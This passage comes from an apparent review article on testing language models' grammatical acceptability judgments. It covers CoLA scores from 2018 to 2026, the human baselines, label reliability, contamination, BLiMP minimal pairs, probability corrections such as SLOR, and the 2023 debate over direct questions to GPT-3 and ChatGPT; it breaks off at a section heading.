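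In a final experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text, always in the active, in up to 2,000 sentences. The more often it occurred, the worse its passive became. This strongly supports the frequency hypothesis, because the verb appeared nowhere else in the text. They also count the result for meaning as support for the hypothesis about meaning, but the verb's passive drop was slightly larger when its sentences described someone or something being strongly affected, the opposite of what that hypothesis predicts. The difference barely reached significance (p = 0.049), and the two versions of the verb had different test sentences, so it may not be a real effect of meaning.

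These experiments establish causes, which the studies of human exposure can't, because the researchers changed one feature of the training text and kept nearly everything else the same. But they establish causes only for models, which learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked, whereas children hear conversation, and adults often repeat a child's mistake in a corrected form. Leong and Linzen treat the results as a hypothesis about people that still needs testing.

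Human ratings of "Seventeen minutes was required by her speech" formed two clusters, one low and one high. The models gave "require" an intermediate passive drop, close to the human average, so they may match the average of two groups of speakers without matching either group. But as few as 13 people rated some sentences, so the two clusters could be due to chance.

### Do models vary as people do?

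If a model represented a whole community, its output should vary about as much as the community's does. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested this for written output in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* They had seven openly available models produce texts in five registers, with 600 texts for each model and register, and counted 67 grammatical features, such as past tenses and attributive adjectives. The models generally varied less than people did in news, fiction, instructions and academic writing, although two were within the human range for academic writing. They varied more than people did in spoken conversation.

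Conversation was also the register in which the models' language differed most from people's, so the extra variety there isn't a sign of success. The study measured the output of models trained to follow instructions, and that training may narrow their style. The probabilities these models assign to people's sentences could still reflect more of the variety in the original training text. The results therefore don't measure how acceptability judgments vary, but they are evidence against treating a model's answers as answers from a random sample of speakers.

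A model might instead resemble one group of people more than another. Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024) tested this in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*. They used the reading times of 61 native German speakers, who also took 13 tests of memory, intelligence, attention and reading. People slow down at words they don't expect. A model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to a word, should predict this slowing better for readers whose expectations are closer to the model's probabilities.

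Surprisal from all five models predicted reading times better for people with smaller vocabularies than for those with larger ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models emulate readers with lower verbal intelligence. A simpler explanation is their finding that people with high verbal scores slow down less at unexpected words, which leaves less for any measure of surprise to predict in that group, however accurate the measure is.

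Their other results don't point to a single type of reader either. Surprisal predicted reading times better for people who scored low on one working-memory test, while entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, predicted them better for high scorers. The models were older (versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mixtral). A comparable study of acceptability would test whether a model's preferences fit some groups of speakers better than others, such as speakers of different dialects or people who read a lot.

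### An individual or a community

On one view, pooled exposure is an advantage because a language belongs to a community, and a model that has learned from millions of its members should estimate their shared norm better than any one speaker could. *CALaMo* (2023) offers a definition of such a norm. In a population of *P* speakers, the grammar at threshold *p* contains the constructions that at least *p* of them use. With *p* = *P* it contains only the constructions everyone uses, and lower thresholds admit more variation. Leong and Linzen's models closely match average human ratings, which supports this view. A benchmark with labels from many speakers can then measure how well a model predicts what most members of the community accept. The result depends on how well the sample represents the community, and web text overrepresents people who write a lot online.

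The opposing view is that competence belongs to individuals. If their grammars differ, an average may describe none of them. In an invented example, three speakers each reject a different construction.

| | Construction 1 | Construction 2 | Construction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Ben | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Cal | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | accepts |

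A model that accepts all three constructions agrees with every majority label, while each speaker agrees with only two. The model gets a perfect score although none of the speakers has the same grammar. In *CALaMo*'s terms, if these speakers use what they accept, their shared grammar contains all three constructions at *p* = 2 and none at *p* = 3.

On this view, a benchmark should test whether one possible speaker could have given all of the model's answers. The Korean speakers who disagree about "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie" each usually keep to one reading with both Korean forms of negation. If half of all speakers accepted a given reading with both forms and the other half with neither, a model could match the average by accepting it half the time with each form, independently. But the model would then accept the reading with only one form in half of all cases, which none of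 these speakers would do.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) suggests treating a model as an individual. It argues that a model's output has the main properties of an idiolect, including stability and uniqueness, but concedes that the term risks anthropomorphising the system. Nieth and colleagues' finding that models from the same developer tend to write alike fits this idea. If a model is treated as an individual, a benchmark could measure how consistent its judgments are with one another, but a consistent model could still have a grammar unlike any speaker's.

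The choice between these views matters little for sentences that nearly everyone judges alike, such as "They can sing", because a model that gets those wrong matches neither the community nor any ordinary member of it. When speakers disagree about a sentence, a majority label can only show whether a model agrees with the larger group. Testing whether the model resembles an individual speaker requires each person's judgments of many sentences. For CoLA, such judgments are public only for the 200 sentences that the five students judged.

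## What does a model's score on CoLA show?

The best language models now match CoLA's labels about as closely as linguistics students do. Such a score shows that a model can tell most acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. It doesn't show that the model knows more grammar than a person, or than a model that scores slightly lower. Most speakers seem to disagree with about 13% of the labels, so a model that matches more than 87% of all the labels must match some that most speakers disagree with.

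### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The first scores are now history. In 2018 the best classifier that Warstadt and colleagues trained had an MCC of 0.341 on new sentences from the sources it had learned from (in-domain), and 0.281 on sentences from the six sources it hadn't (out-of-domain). Classifiers built on BERT and its successor RoBERTa roughly doubled these figures, as Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023) report in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*

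Chat models can judge sentences without training on CoLA. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to judge the in-domain sentences. Its answers had an MCC of 0.693, or 0.723 when the question included two solved examples. The latest scores for chat models come from *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (August 2025), in which Xing, Huang and colleagues asked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a plain question without examples. They also trained two smaller models on CoLA's labels.

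The table gives MCCs, with the year in which researchers published them.

| Model | Did researchers train it on CoLA's labels? | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model scored by string probability, 2018 | only to set the cutoff | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Best classifier, 2018 | yes | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| BERT, 2023 | yes | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| RoBERTa, 2023 | yes | 0.692 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | no | 0.666 | 0.682 |
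| Qwen2.5-72B, 2025 | no | 0.738 | 0.669 |
| Average of the eight chat models, 2025 | no | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 2025 | yes | 0.733 | 0.643 |
| Majority of the five students | no | 0.695 | 0.815 |

The comparison is rough because Warstadt and colleagues scored their models on the test sentences, whose labels are private, while the later scores are for the development sentences, whose labels are public. The students' two figures come from the table in the CoLA paper and average 0.755, which is higher than the 0.713 in the paper's text.

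The best classifier of 2018 labeled 77.2% of the in-domain sentences and 73.2% of the out-of-domain sentences correctly. GPT-4o scored 85.6% and 86.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.8% and 85.8%.

Nobody appears to have published a CoLA score for the leading chat models of 2026. The scores from that year are for small networks trained for tasks such as sorting text. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) report MCCs on the development sentences of 0.651 for ModernBERT-base, 0.649 for their own EdgeCoder-31M and 0.590 for BERT. EdgeCoder's score is the best of 40 training runs with different settings. When Beauchemin and Khoury trained BERT ten times, its in-domain MCC had a standard deviation of 0.03. If EdgeCoder's runs varied as much and the settings were equally good, the best of 40 would exceed the average by about 0.06.

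*M-GATE* is the closest thing to a current test of the leading models. It collects their yes-or-no verdicts on private sentences in 30 languages, and the best of more than 50 models had an MCC of only 0.36. But linguists chose those sentences because they were hard for models, and judged them by each language's official standard, so the low score doesn't show that models have got worse since 2025.

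### Above 87%, a higher score can mean less agreement with speakers

A model that always gave the students' majority verdict would score 87% on CoLA. A model that always reproduced CoLA's labels would score 100%, although it would match that verdict on only 87% of the sentences.

Real models fall somewhere between these two. When the students' majority and the label differ, a yes-or-no answer has to match exactly one of them. Let *x* be the share of all sentences on which a model sides with the label against the majority. Then

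agreement with speakers = score + 0.13 − 2*x*

Researchers who know only the score don't know *x*, so they can work out only a range:

| Score against the labels | Lowest possible agreement with speakers | Highest possible agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 93% |
| 87% | 74% | 100% |
| 90% | 77% | 97% |
| 95% | 82% | 92% |
| 100% | 87% | 87% |

Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 88.8% in-domain, could therefore agree with the majority of speakers on between 76% and 98% of the sentences. The students' answers are public, so researchers could narrow this range by checking a model's answers on the disputed sentences, though there are only about 26 of them.

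A model that agrees with the label rather than with the students may be right, since the linguist may have judged the sentence in a context that the students didn't have. But a model given only the sentence can't infer that context unless it has learned how linguists tend to use such examples.

### How precise is the human baseline?

The students judged only 200 sentences, so the 95% interval for their score of 87% is about 82–92%. The interval for their MCC of 0.713 is roughly 0.61 to 0.82, which includes the score of every chat model in the table. Beating the human baseline by a point or two is therefore very weak evidence that a model judges acceptability better than the students did.

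The students' majority judgment matched 91% of the out-of-domain labels and GPT-4o matched 86.6%, but this difference could also easily be due to chance. The students judged only 100 of those sentences, so the 4.4-point gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

### How unreliable labels lower a correlation

Random errors in the labels lower every judge's score, even that of a judge who makes no errors. Since MCC is a correlation, a standard formula from psychological testing applies to it:

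observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the judge)

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent sets of judgments of the same kind, such as labels from two linguists. Nobody seems to have measured it for CoLA's labels, because that would require linguists to judge the sentences again.

Suppose the labels have a reliability of 0.7, and that both a person and a model would have a correlation of 0.9 with them if nobody made random errors. If the person's verdicts have a reliability of 0.8, their MCC will be

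0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67

A model that gives the same answer every time has a reliability of 1, so its MCC will be

0.9 × √(0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.75

The model scores higher although it knows no more grammar than the person. Its advantage is smaller over the majority vote of several people, because voting already removes most careless answers. The students' majority vote had an MCC only 0.016 higher than the average student's according to the CoLA paper's text, or about 0.06 higher according to its table.

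The formula accounts only for random errors, but a model could also outscore ordinary speakers by learning a standard that linguists share and other speakers don't.

### Could a model know more grammar than people?

A model can't easily know English grammar better than English speakers do, because on the usual view the grammar is what the speakers know. It could apply that grammar more consistently, for instance by not losing track of a long sentence, but then it should also have an advantage on out-of-domain sources, which nobody used for training. On those sources, the students have the highest MCC in the table. The best of the eight chat models, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, reached 0.687.

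However, better grammatical knowledge is a good explanation of the rise in scores since 2018. Out-of-domain accuracy rose 13.4 points, from 73.2% to 86.6%. The students' majority disputed 9% of the out-of-domain labels. Even if models had gone from matching none of those labels to matching all of them, more than four points of the gain would have to come from sentences on which the students and the labels agree.

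Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using only the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a sentence. Although it never trained on CoLA's labels, the classifier separated CoLA's acceptable sentences from its unacceptable ones better than string probability did. It did worse than string probability on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in how plausible they are, which suggests it picked up something closer to grammar than to meaning.

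### Learning what linguists' examples are like

A model trained on CoLA's labels can also learn patterns that the example sentences share. The scores of trained models drop more on sentences from unseen sources, which supports this. In the tests by Xing and colleagues, the MCCs of the two models trained on the labels were on average 0.08 lower out-of-domain than in-domain, compared with 0.02 lower for the eight chat models without such training. The difference, 0.06, is a rough estimate of how much the trained models gained from patterns specific to the sources they were trained on. The 2018 results are similar, with a drop of 0.06 for the best classifier and 0.015 for the language model that used the labels only to set its cutoff.

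The size of the drop depends on which sources researchers hold out. Warstadt and colleagues divided the corpus in five other ways and retrained their classifier each time. It scored 0.162 higher on the familiar sources in one division and 0.024 higher on the unfamiliar ones in another.

A classifier may learn some real grammar from familiar sources, since each source concentrates on certain constructions, but some of what it learns is probably convention. For example, CoLA labels "Mary listens to the Grateful Dead, she gets depressed" acceptable. A reasoning model's output in the 2025 tests mentioned that people write such sentences informally, but labeled this one unacceptable because formal English doesn't allow a comma to join two clauses. A model that has learned to ignore schoolbook rules, as CoLA does, will label the sentence correctly without having any more knowledge of how English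 speakers talk.

Models also need few examples to improve. Warstadt and colleagues found that about 300 of CoLA's 8,551 training sentences could give their classifiers much of the benefit of the full set. They concluded that training mostly taught the classifiers to use grammatical knowledge they already had. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an MCC of 0.372 on CoLA without examples and 0.670 with two. The examples may have helped by showing the model what kind of verdict the researchers wanted, since two sentences are too few to teach it English grammar.

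The remaining 8,000 or so sentences were of some use, because the 2018 classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. Zhang and colleagues also trained a multilingual network on Russian labels alone, and it had an MCC of 0.503 on the English sentences, compared with 0.717 when they trained it on CoLA's labels instead. The first score can't depend on the habits of English examples, although Russian and English linguists may share some conventions. The increase could come from learning English grammar, CoLA's conventions, or both.

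Training on a similar task also raises a model's CoLA score. Park, Lee and Kang warned in *UltraBERT* (October 2026) that CoLA can distort comparisons between training methods. In one popular method, a network learns to spot words that a second network has swapped into a text. Training this way raised the CoLA score from 0.616 to 0.715, while the average for the other GLUE tasks changed by only half a point. EdgeCoder-31M was trained this way, which may be why it matches ModernBERT-base on CoLA, even though ModernBERT-base is nearly five times as large and does better on GLUE overall.

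This kind of practice also helps with unfamiliar sources. Warstadt and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2018 by first training a network to tell real sentences from fake ones. This raised the MCC from 0.278 to 0.341 in-domain and from 0.155 to 0.281 out-of-domain, so the gain was larger on unfamiliar sources. The network had evidently learned something general about what is wrong with bad sentences. But a network with a higher CoLA score may simply have had more practice at detecting odd words, and may be no better at other language tasks.

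### Could models have seen the answers?

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text includes its test data. CoLA's development sentences and their labels have been online since 2018, and the training text may also include the textbooks and articles they came from, with the stars that mark unacceptable sentences. Using the development set from unfamiliar sources doesn't avoid this problem, because the download contains both development sets.

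It is reasonable to suspect that the large chat models have seen some of CoLA's labels, because models have memorised other datasets. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) documents that ChatGPT could reproduce the opening lines of a well-known collection of labelled news text. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) cites evidence that GPT-4 had seen examples from WNLI, which is another task in GLUE.

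Memorisation seems to have had a limited effect on the scores. A model that could recall all the labels would score close to 100%, but the chat models in the 2025 tests got 83–89% of the sentences right. Having seen some of the labels also doesn't guarantee a high score. Zhang and colleagues tested mTk, a multilingual model whose training data included CoLA, and its MCC was only 0.391. Partial memorisation could still account for a few points, and the differences people usually care about are about that size.

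CoLA's mistakes can help show whether a model has already seen its labels. At the estimated rate of 1–2%, about 10 to 20 of the 1,043 development sentences contain scanning errors. If an error removed the star that marked a sentence as unacceptable, CoLA labels that sentence acceptable, and no knowledge of grammar would lead a model to do the same. A model that reproduces most of these wrong labels has probably seen them. A larger test would compare a model's score on CoLA with its score on new sentences of the same kind, which linguists would have to write and keep private.

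Of the three explanations for a score above the human baseline, learned conventions have the most direct support, at least for models trained on the labels. For chat models, learned conventions are hard to distinguish from contamination because developers rarely disclose their training data. The models' advantage over people may also be too small to need an explanation.

### What CoLA is still good for

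CoLA can still show large differences between models. The gap between the best classifier of 2018 and the chat models of 2025 is far too wide to be due to the choice of sentences, and disputed labels can't account for all of it. But a difference of 0.02 between two recent models could come from training settings, a few disputed labels or a little memorisation.

CoLA results can also show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, if researchers report more than one number. Proskurina and colleagues found that BERT accepted 94.3% of the acceptable sentences but rejected only 55.6% of those with a syntactic error. They then built a second classifier from measurements of BERT's attention, which is how strongly the network links each word to the others. This classifier accepted fewer of the acceptable sentences (84.5%) but rejected more of those with a syntactic error (73.0%). Yet the two classifiers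 had almost the same out-of-domain MCC (0.561 and 0.556).

Another good use of CoLA is to keep it out of training and only test on it, as Wang and colleagues did. They measured how often a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. This measure needs no cutoff between good and bad, so a model doesn't lose points for being stricter or more lenient than the linguists. Disputed labels still lower the result, but they do so for every method compared.

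The safest comparisons use sentences whose acceptability nobody disputes. Warstadt and colleagues wrote some to supplement CoLA, such as "What did John fry?" and "What did John fry the potato?" They kept the sentences short and expected most people to judge all of them correctly. Their 2018 classifiers learned the basic order of subject, verb and object, but showed no sign of learning how a question word relates to a gap later in the sentence. This failure is much better evidence of missing grammatical knowledge than a low score on the whole corpus, because disputed labels can't explain it. Researchers could select similar sentences from CoLA, but they would first have to find out which of its labels speakers agree with.

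## Do minimal pairs, graded ratings or direct questions give a fairer test?

Minimal pairs are the fairest way to test whether a language model distinguishes a particular grammatical contrast, because the two sentences have nearly the same meaning. But a model can get many pairs right based only on which words tend to follow each other, and the result doesn't show how bad the worse sentence is. Graded ratings measure that, and recent models' ratings match people's closely on some kinds of sentence. Direct questions are closest to what linguists ask people, but in early 2023 they made chat models look much worse at grammar than other tests did.

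### What BLiMP tests

BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) is a widely used set of English sentence pairs. Alex Warstadt, Samuel Bowman and five other researchers wrote sentence templates and had a program fill them with words, producing 67 sets of 1,000 pairs that cover 12 areas of grammar. One pair is "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

This design avoids two weaknesses of single-sentence tests. It doesn't need a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable, and with 1,000 versions of a contrast, one odd word can't determine the result. But individual speakers chose the intended sentence only 88.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from strange meanings rather than doubtful grammar, since templates produce sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". *The Acceptability Delta Criterion* (Vázquez Martínez, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Sprouse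 and others in which implausible meanings distorted people's answers even in a forced choice.

Models' accuracy varies widely with the construction. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 78% of pairs right overall. It got 98% right on pairs like the one about the cats, but only 70% on islands and 68% on words such as "ever" that need a negation nearby.

Similar sets of minimal pairs now exist for other languages, and some, such as BLiMP-NL for Dutch and TurBLiMP for Turkish, include human acceptability ratings. With ratings for each sentence, a researcher can see whether people find one sentence good and the other bad, or dislike both, and can set aside pairs that people barely distinguish.

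Pairs can also be too easy, and ratings don't solve that problem. Sprouse and others had tested sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook on English speakers, and Vázquez Martínez assembled 2,365 pairs from them. He used the pairs to test a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. After a correction for length and word frequency, the model chose the acceptable sentence in 75% of the pairs. Vázquez Martínez argues that either this simple model has learned three quarters of the grammar that syntacticians study, or the test is too lenient. The second seems much more likely. Guessing gives 50%, so a model that could tell the sentences apart in only half of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also score 75%.

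### How a pair cancels out meaning

Since an improbable sentence can be perfectly grammatical, it isn't obvious that probabilities should reveal anything about grammar. Hu and colleagues derive when they do. They assume that a writer starts with a message, *m*, and then either expresses it correctly or makes an error. The probability of a sentence is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

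P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | *m*, correct or not) × P(correct or not | *m*) × P(*m*)

Three further assumptions simplify this. Each message has exactly one correct sentence, errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, and an error usually produces something close to the correct sentence. A grammatical sentence then gets nearly all its probability from its own message:

P(good) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(*m*) ≈ P(*m*)

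An ungrammatical sentence that is one error away from it has a probability of

P(bad) ≈ ε × *A* × P(*m*)

Here *A* depends on how many different errors are possible, and on whether the same bad sentence could also be a slip for some other message. Dividing one probability by the other removes the message:

P(good) / P(bad) ≈ 1 / (ε × *A*)

Without a matched pair, the message remains. Suppose that an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and take one common message and one rare one, with invented probabilities:

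| | Correct sentence | Sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

In each row, the correct sentence is more probable than the faulty one. But the correct sentence with the rare message is less probable than the faulty sentence with the common message, so no probability cutoff separates correct sentences from faulty ones. Wang and colleagues give a realistic example. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, yet people are almost certainly more likely to write it than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

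The derivation also shows when a pair will mislead. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" isn't, but people write about "he" far more often than about Cordelia, so a model that gives the second sentence a higher probability may still know the rule. The assumption that *A* is constant can fail too. GPT-2 presumably gets the pair about the moons wrong because "The moon emerge" could also be a mistake for the much more common "The moon emerges".

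### The test on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 existing English and Chinese pairs. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and two smaller models for Chinese.

They predicted that the two sentences in a pair would have correlated log probabilities, because both depend on the same message. They found a strong correlation in both languages, and it was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. They measured that difference by comparing the sentences' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes to represent meaning.

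They also predicted that the more people's ratings of the two sentences differ, the more the log probabilities should differ. This held for the English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and for Chinese textbook pairs, and another team has reported similar results for Dutch. Hu and colleagues first had to drop the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. One published pair, for example, contrasts a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". In English, ratings and probabilities were more strongly related when the paired sentences were closer in meaning, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese.

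The last prediction was that probability would separate unpaired sentences poorly. For five English datasets, including CoLA, Hu and colleagues calculated AUC, which is how often a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even when they corrected the probabilities for length and word frequency. On the matched pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

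The evidence for the theory is that models separate matched pairs better than unpaired sentences. Poor separation of unpaired sentences wouldn't support it alone, because a model that knew no grammar would also separate them poorly. Accuracy on pairs and AUC both measure how often the good sentence scores higher, and differ only in which bad sentence the researcher compares it with. Wang and colleagues report both figures for the same BLiMP sentences, and Llama 3.1 scores 78% with matched pairs and about 60% with random ones. Since the model and the sentences are the same, the drop must come from comparing sentences with different messages and words.

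Language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap. Hu and colleagues find this puzzling, but their own theory explains much of it. In the table of invented probabilities, each correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its faulty version. A model that wrote sentences with those probabilities would make an error about once in 1,000 sentences, even though no probability cutoff could separate its good sentences from its bad ones.

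### Do people need a comparison too?

Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther draw a different conclusion from the overlap. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart, so a model that needs the counterpart differs from people. If probability reflected grammatical knowledge, some cutoff should also separate good sentences from bad. The best cutoffs they found for two GPT-3 models classified only 60% and 58% of a set of English test sentences correctly. They also suggest that models may prefer the good sentence in a pair merely because sentences like it are more common in the training text.

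Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the abilities of whoever takes it. Models learn to predict text, and their raw probabilities were not meant to be judgments of grammaticality.

The failed cutoffs show that string probability is a poor measure of acceptability, which Hu and colleagues accept. They don't show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge, because the theory predicts the same failure for a model that has it. People also do better with a comparison. In the English studies, one person's answers matched the linguist's 85% of the time on pairs but 73% on single sentences. The suggestion about common sentences is harder to dismiss. The theory explains why a model that has learned the grammar should get pairs right, but the trigram model shows that many pairs can be answered correctly without that knowledge.

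### Correcting probabilities to predict ratings

Lau, Clark and Lappin tried to recover a rating from the probability of a single sentence. Their most successful correction is called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio):

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(its words separately)) / number of words

The second term is what the log probability would be if the words were drawn independently, each at its usual frequency. Suppose "I saw a cat" has a log probability of −14 and "I saw a yak" has −21, because "yak" is a rarer word. If the second terms are −24 and −31, both sentences have a SLOR of 10/4 = 2.5. The correction removes the effect of a rare word, but an unusual message still lowers the score. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" gets a lower score because its words don't normally go together, even if each is common.

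*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews how well such scores have predicted human ratings. In the original 2017 work, the best neural network's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with average ratings. By 2020, BERT and a similar model reached 0.70–0.74 with a different correction for length.

Lappin also reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who asked several models to rate sentences written after the models' training had ended. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for two much smaller open models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the sentences, so they aren't strictly comparable with the older figures.

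The experiment also compared asking models for ratings with reading their probabilities. Asking worked better for InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose length-corrected probabilities correlated with human ratings at only 0.72 and 0.79. LLaVA-1.5 wasn't trained to follow this kind of instruction, and its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39, although its probabilities predicted human ratings about as well as the other models' did. Which method is fairer therefore depends on whether the model can handle direct questions.

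High correlations are also easier to get with these sentences than with linguists' examples. Both Lau and colleagues and Jang and colleagues made their bad sentences by machine-translating good ones into another language and back. The results range from fluent to garbled, which makes them easier to rank by acceptability. A model could rank them well and still miss a subtle contrast.

Models and people also respond differently to context, so good agreement on isolated sentences doesn't guarantee agreement on sentences in context. When people read a passage before rating a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, even if the passage is irrelevant. Lau and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of processing the passage. A picture has almost no such effect on people, but it does shift models' ratings.

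### Matching the size of a difference

Vázquez Martínez proposed a stricter way to score pairs, the acceptability delta criterion. It compares the difference between a model's two scores with the difference between people's two ratings, after converting both to standard deviations. The model has to prefer the same sentence as people do, and the two differences must be within a set tolerance of each other. These are some of the results on the 2,365 pairs:

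| Model | Prefers the acceptable sentence | Difference within 1 of people's | Difference within 0.5 of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large, lower-case) | 87% | 66% | 38% |
| BERT (large, with capitals), trained on CoLA | 94% | 56% | 31% |
| Trigram model, corrected by SLOR | 75% | 52% | 30% |

The paper's abstract reports the best ordinary score, 94%, and the best strict score, 38%, but they come from different models. The model that scored 94% on the ordinary measure scored 31% on the strict one, hardly better than the trigram model. Training BERT on CoLA made it better at choosing the right sentence but worse at matching the size of the difference, as one might expect from training on yes-or-no labels.

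However, Vázquez Martínez's method of scoring that classifier's verdicts also put it at a disadvantage. He multiplied each verdict, 1 or −1, by the model's confidence in it, which is always at least one half. No sentence could then score between −0.5 and 0.5, so before standardising, the scores of two sentences could never differ by an amount between 0.5 and 1.

The criterion also lacks a human baseline, and one person might not do much better than BERT. Suppose slips and personal taste cause half of the variance in a person's standardised ratings. Each rating then differs from the group's average with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the difference between two ratings has an error with a standard deviation of about 1. That person would come within 0.5 of the group's average difference on only 38% of the pairs. A correlation is easier to interpret, and BERT's differences correlated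 only moderately with people's, at 0.38–0.39 without training on CoLA.

BERT dates from 2018, and GPT-4o's ratings suggest that newer models track degrees of acceptability much better, although a correlation across single sentences is a less strict measure than this criterion.

### Three models that usually said yes

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models direct questions about 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, from eight areas of grammar. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked each model about each sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model.

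The published rates of correct answers and of "yes" answers imply the other figures in this table:

| Model | Correct overall | Said yes | Accepted good sentences | Rejected bad sentences | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text-davinci-002 | 59% | 60% | 69% | 49% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-003 | 56% | 89% | 95% | 17% | 0.18 |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57% | 75% | 82% | 32% | 0.16 |

The three models differed greatly in how readily they said yes but hardly at all in how well they told good sentences from bad. When asked the same question again, they changed their answer roughly a fifth of the time, averaged over models and sentences.

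Some of that instability probably comes from the default settings Dentella and colleagues used, under which chat systems normally pick each word partly at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% will change its answer on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of repeats, but it would be perfectly consistent if it always gave its more probable answer. The models still failed on ungrammatical sentences when Dentella and colleagues removed the inconsistency by counting only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 75% to 85%.

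### Were people as stable as claimed?

Dentella and colleagues asked 80 native speakers the same question and describe people as "universally good in providing stable and accurate judgments". People rejected ungrammatical sentences far more reliably than the models, but on grammatical sentences people and models didn't differ significantly in accuracy or stability. Nor were people significantly more stable than the models at the start of the session. They became steadier as the sentences were repeated, while the models didn't. The comparison included only three models and could have missed a real difference, so it doesn't prove that people start out as unstable as models. Still, much of the evidence for human stability comes from repetition.

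Memory could explain that. Participants typically finished all 110 sentences in about nine minutes, so each test sentence came back roughly once a minute. Someone who remembers pressing "correct" a minute ago will probably press it again. A retest weeks later, like the one with Korean speakers, would be much better evidence that people's judgments are stable.

The participants could also compare sentences in a way the models could not. Each person saw five good and five bad sentences from a single area of grammar, in random order, while the models got all eight areas mixed together. After a few rounds, people could work out what distinguished the good sentences from the bad, and their accuracy did rise although nobody told them the answers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people, unlike models, can judge a sentence without comparing it to others.

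A few of the labels are also questionable as a standard for ordinary speakers. One sentence marked ungrammatical, about an athlete's stolen trophy, has no verb for the athlete, just as the chef sentence has none for the waiter. English speakers often miss such a gap. Another sentence is labeled grammatical, but Dentella and colleagues concede that sticklers would reject it for using "who" instead of "whom".

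### The reply and the rejoinder

Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and three other researchers replied in 2024. They arranged the test sentences in minimal pairs, and the two GPT-3 models nearly always gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They also asked the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 direct questions, and both models did better than the human participants.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther answered that minimal pairs held models to an easier standard than people, because people had judged single sentences and the models only had to rank two. They also objected that the paper they were answering had left one model's response, an unrelated sentence about a history lesson, out of the count instead of marking it wrong. They accepted that the newer models did better on direct questions, but pointed out that the test sentences were online by then, so the models might have seen them.

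The minimal pairs are still evidence of what the GPT-3 models had learned, although the criticism of them is right if the aim is to compare people and models on the same task. Contamination could have helped GPT-4, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's ratings also matched people's on sentences written after its training. By 2025, chat models that were asked directly agreed with CoLA's labels about as often as linguistics students did, so the strong bias towards "yes" is best treated as a finding about three early models.

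### The same ChatGPT with other questions

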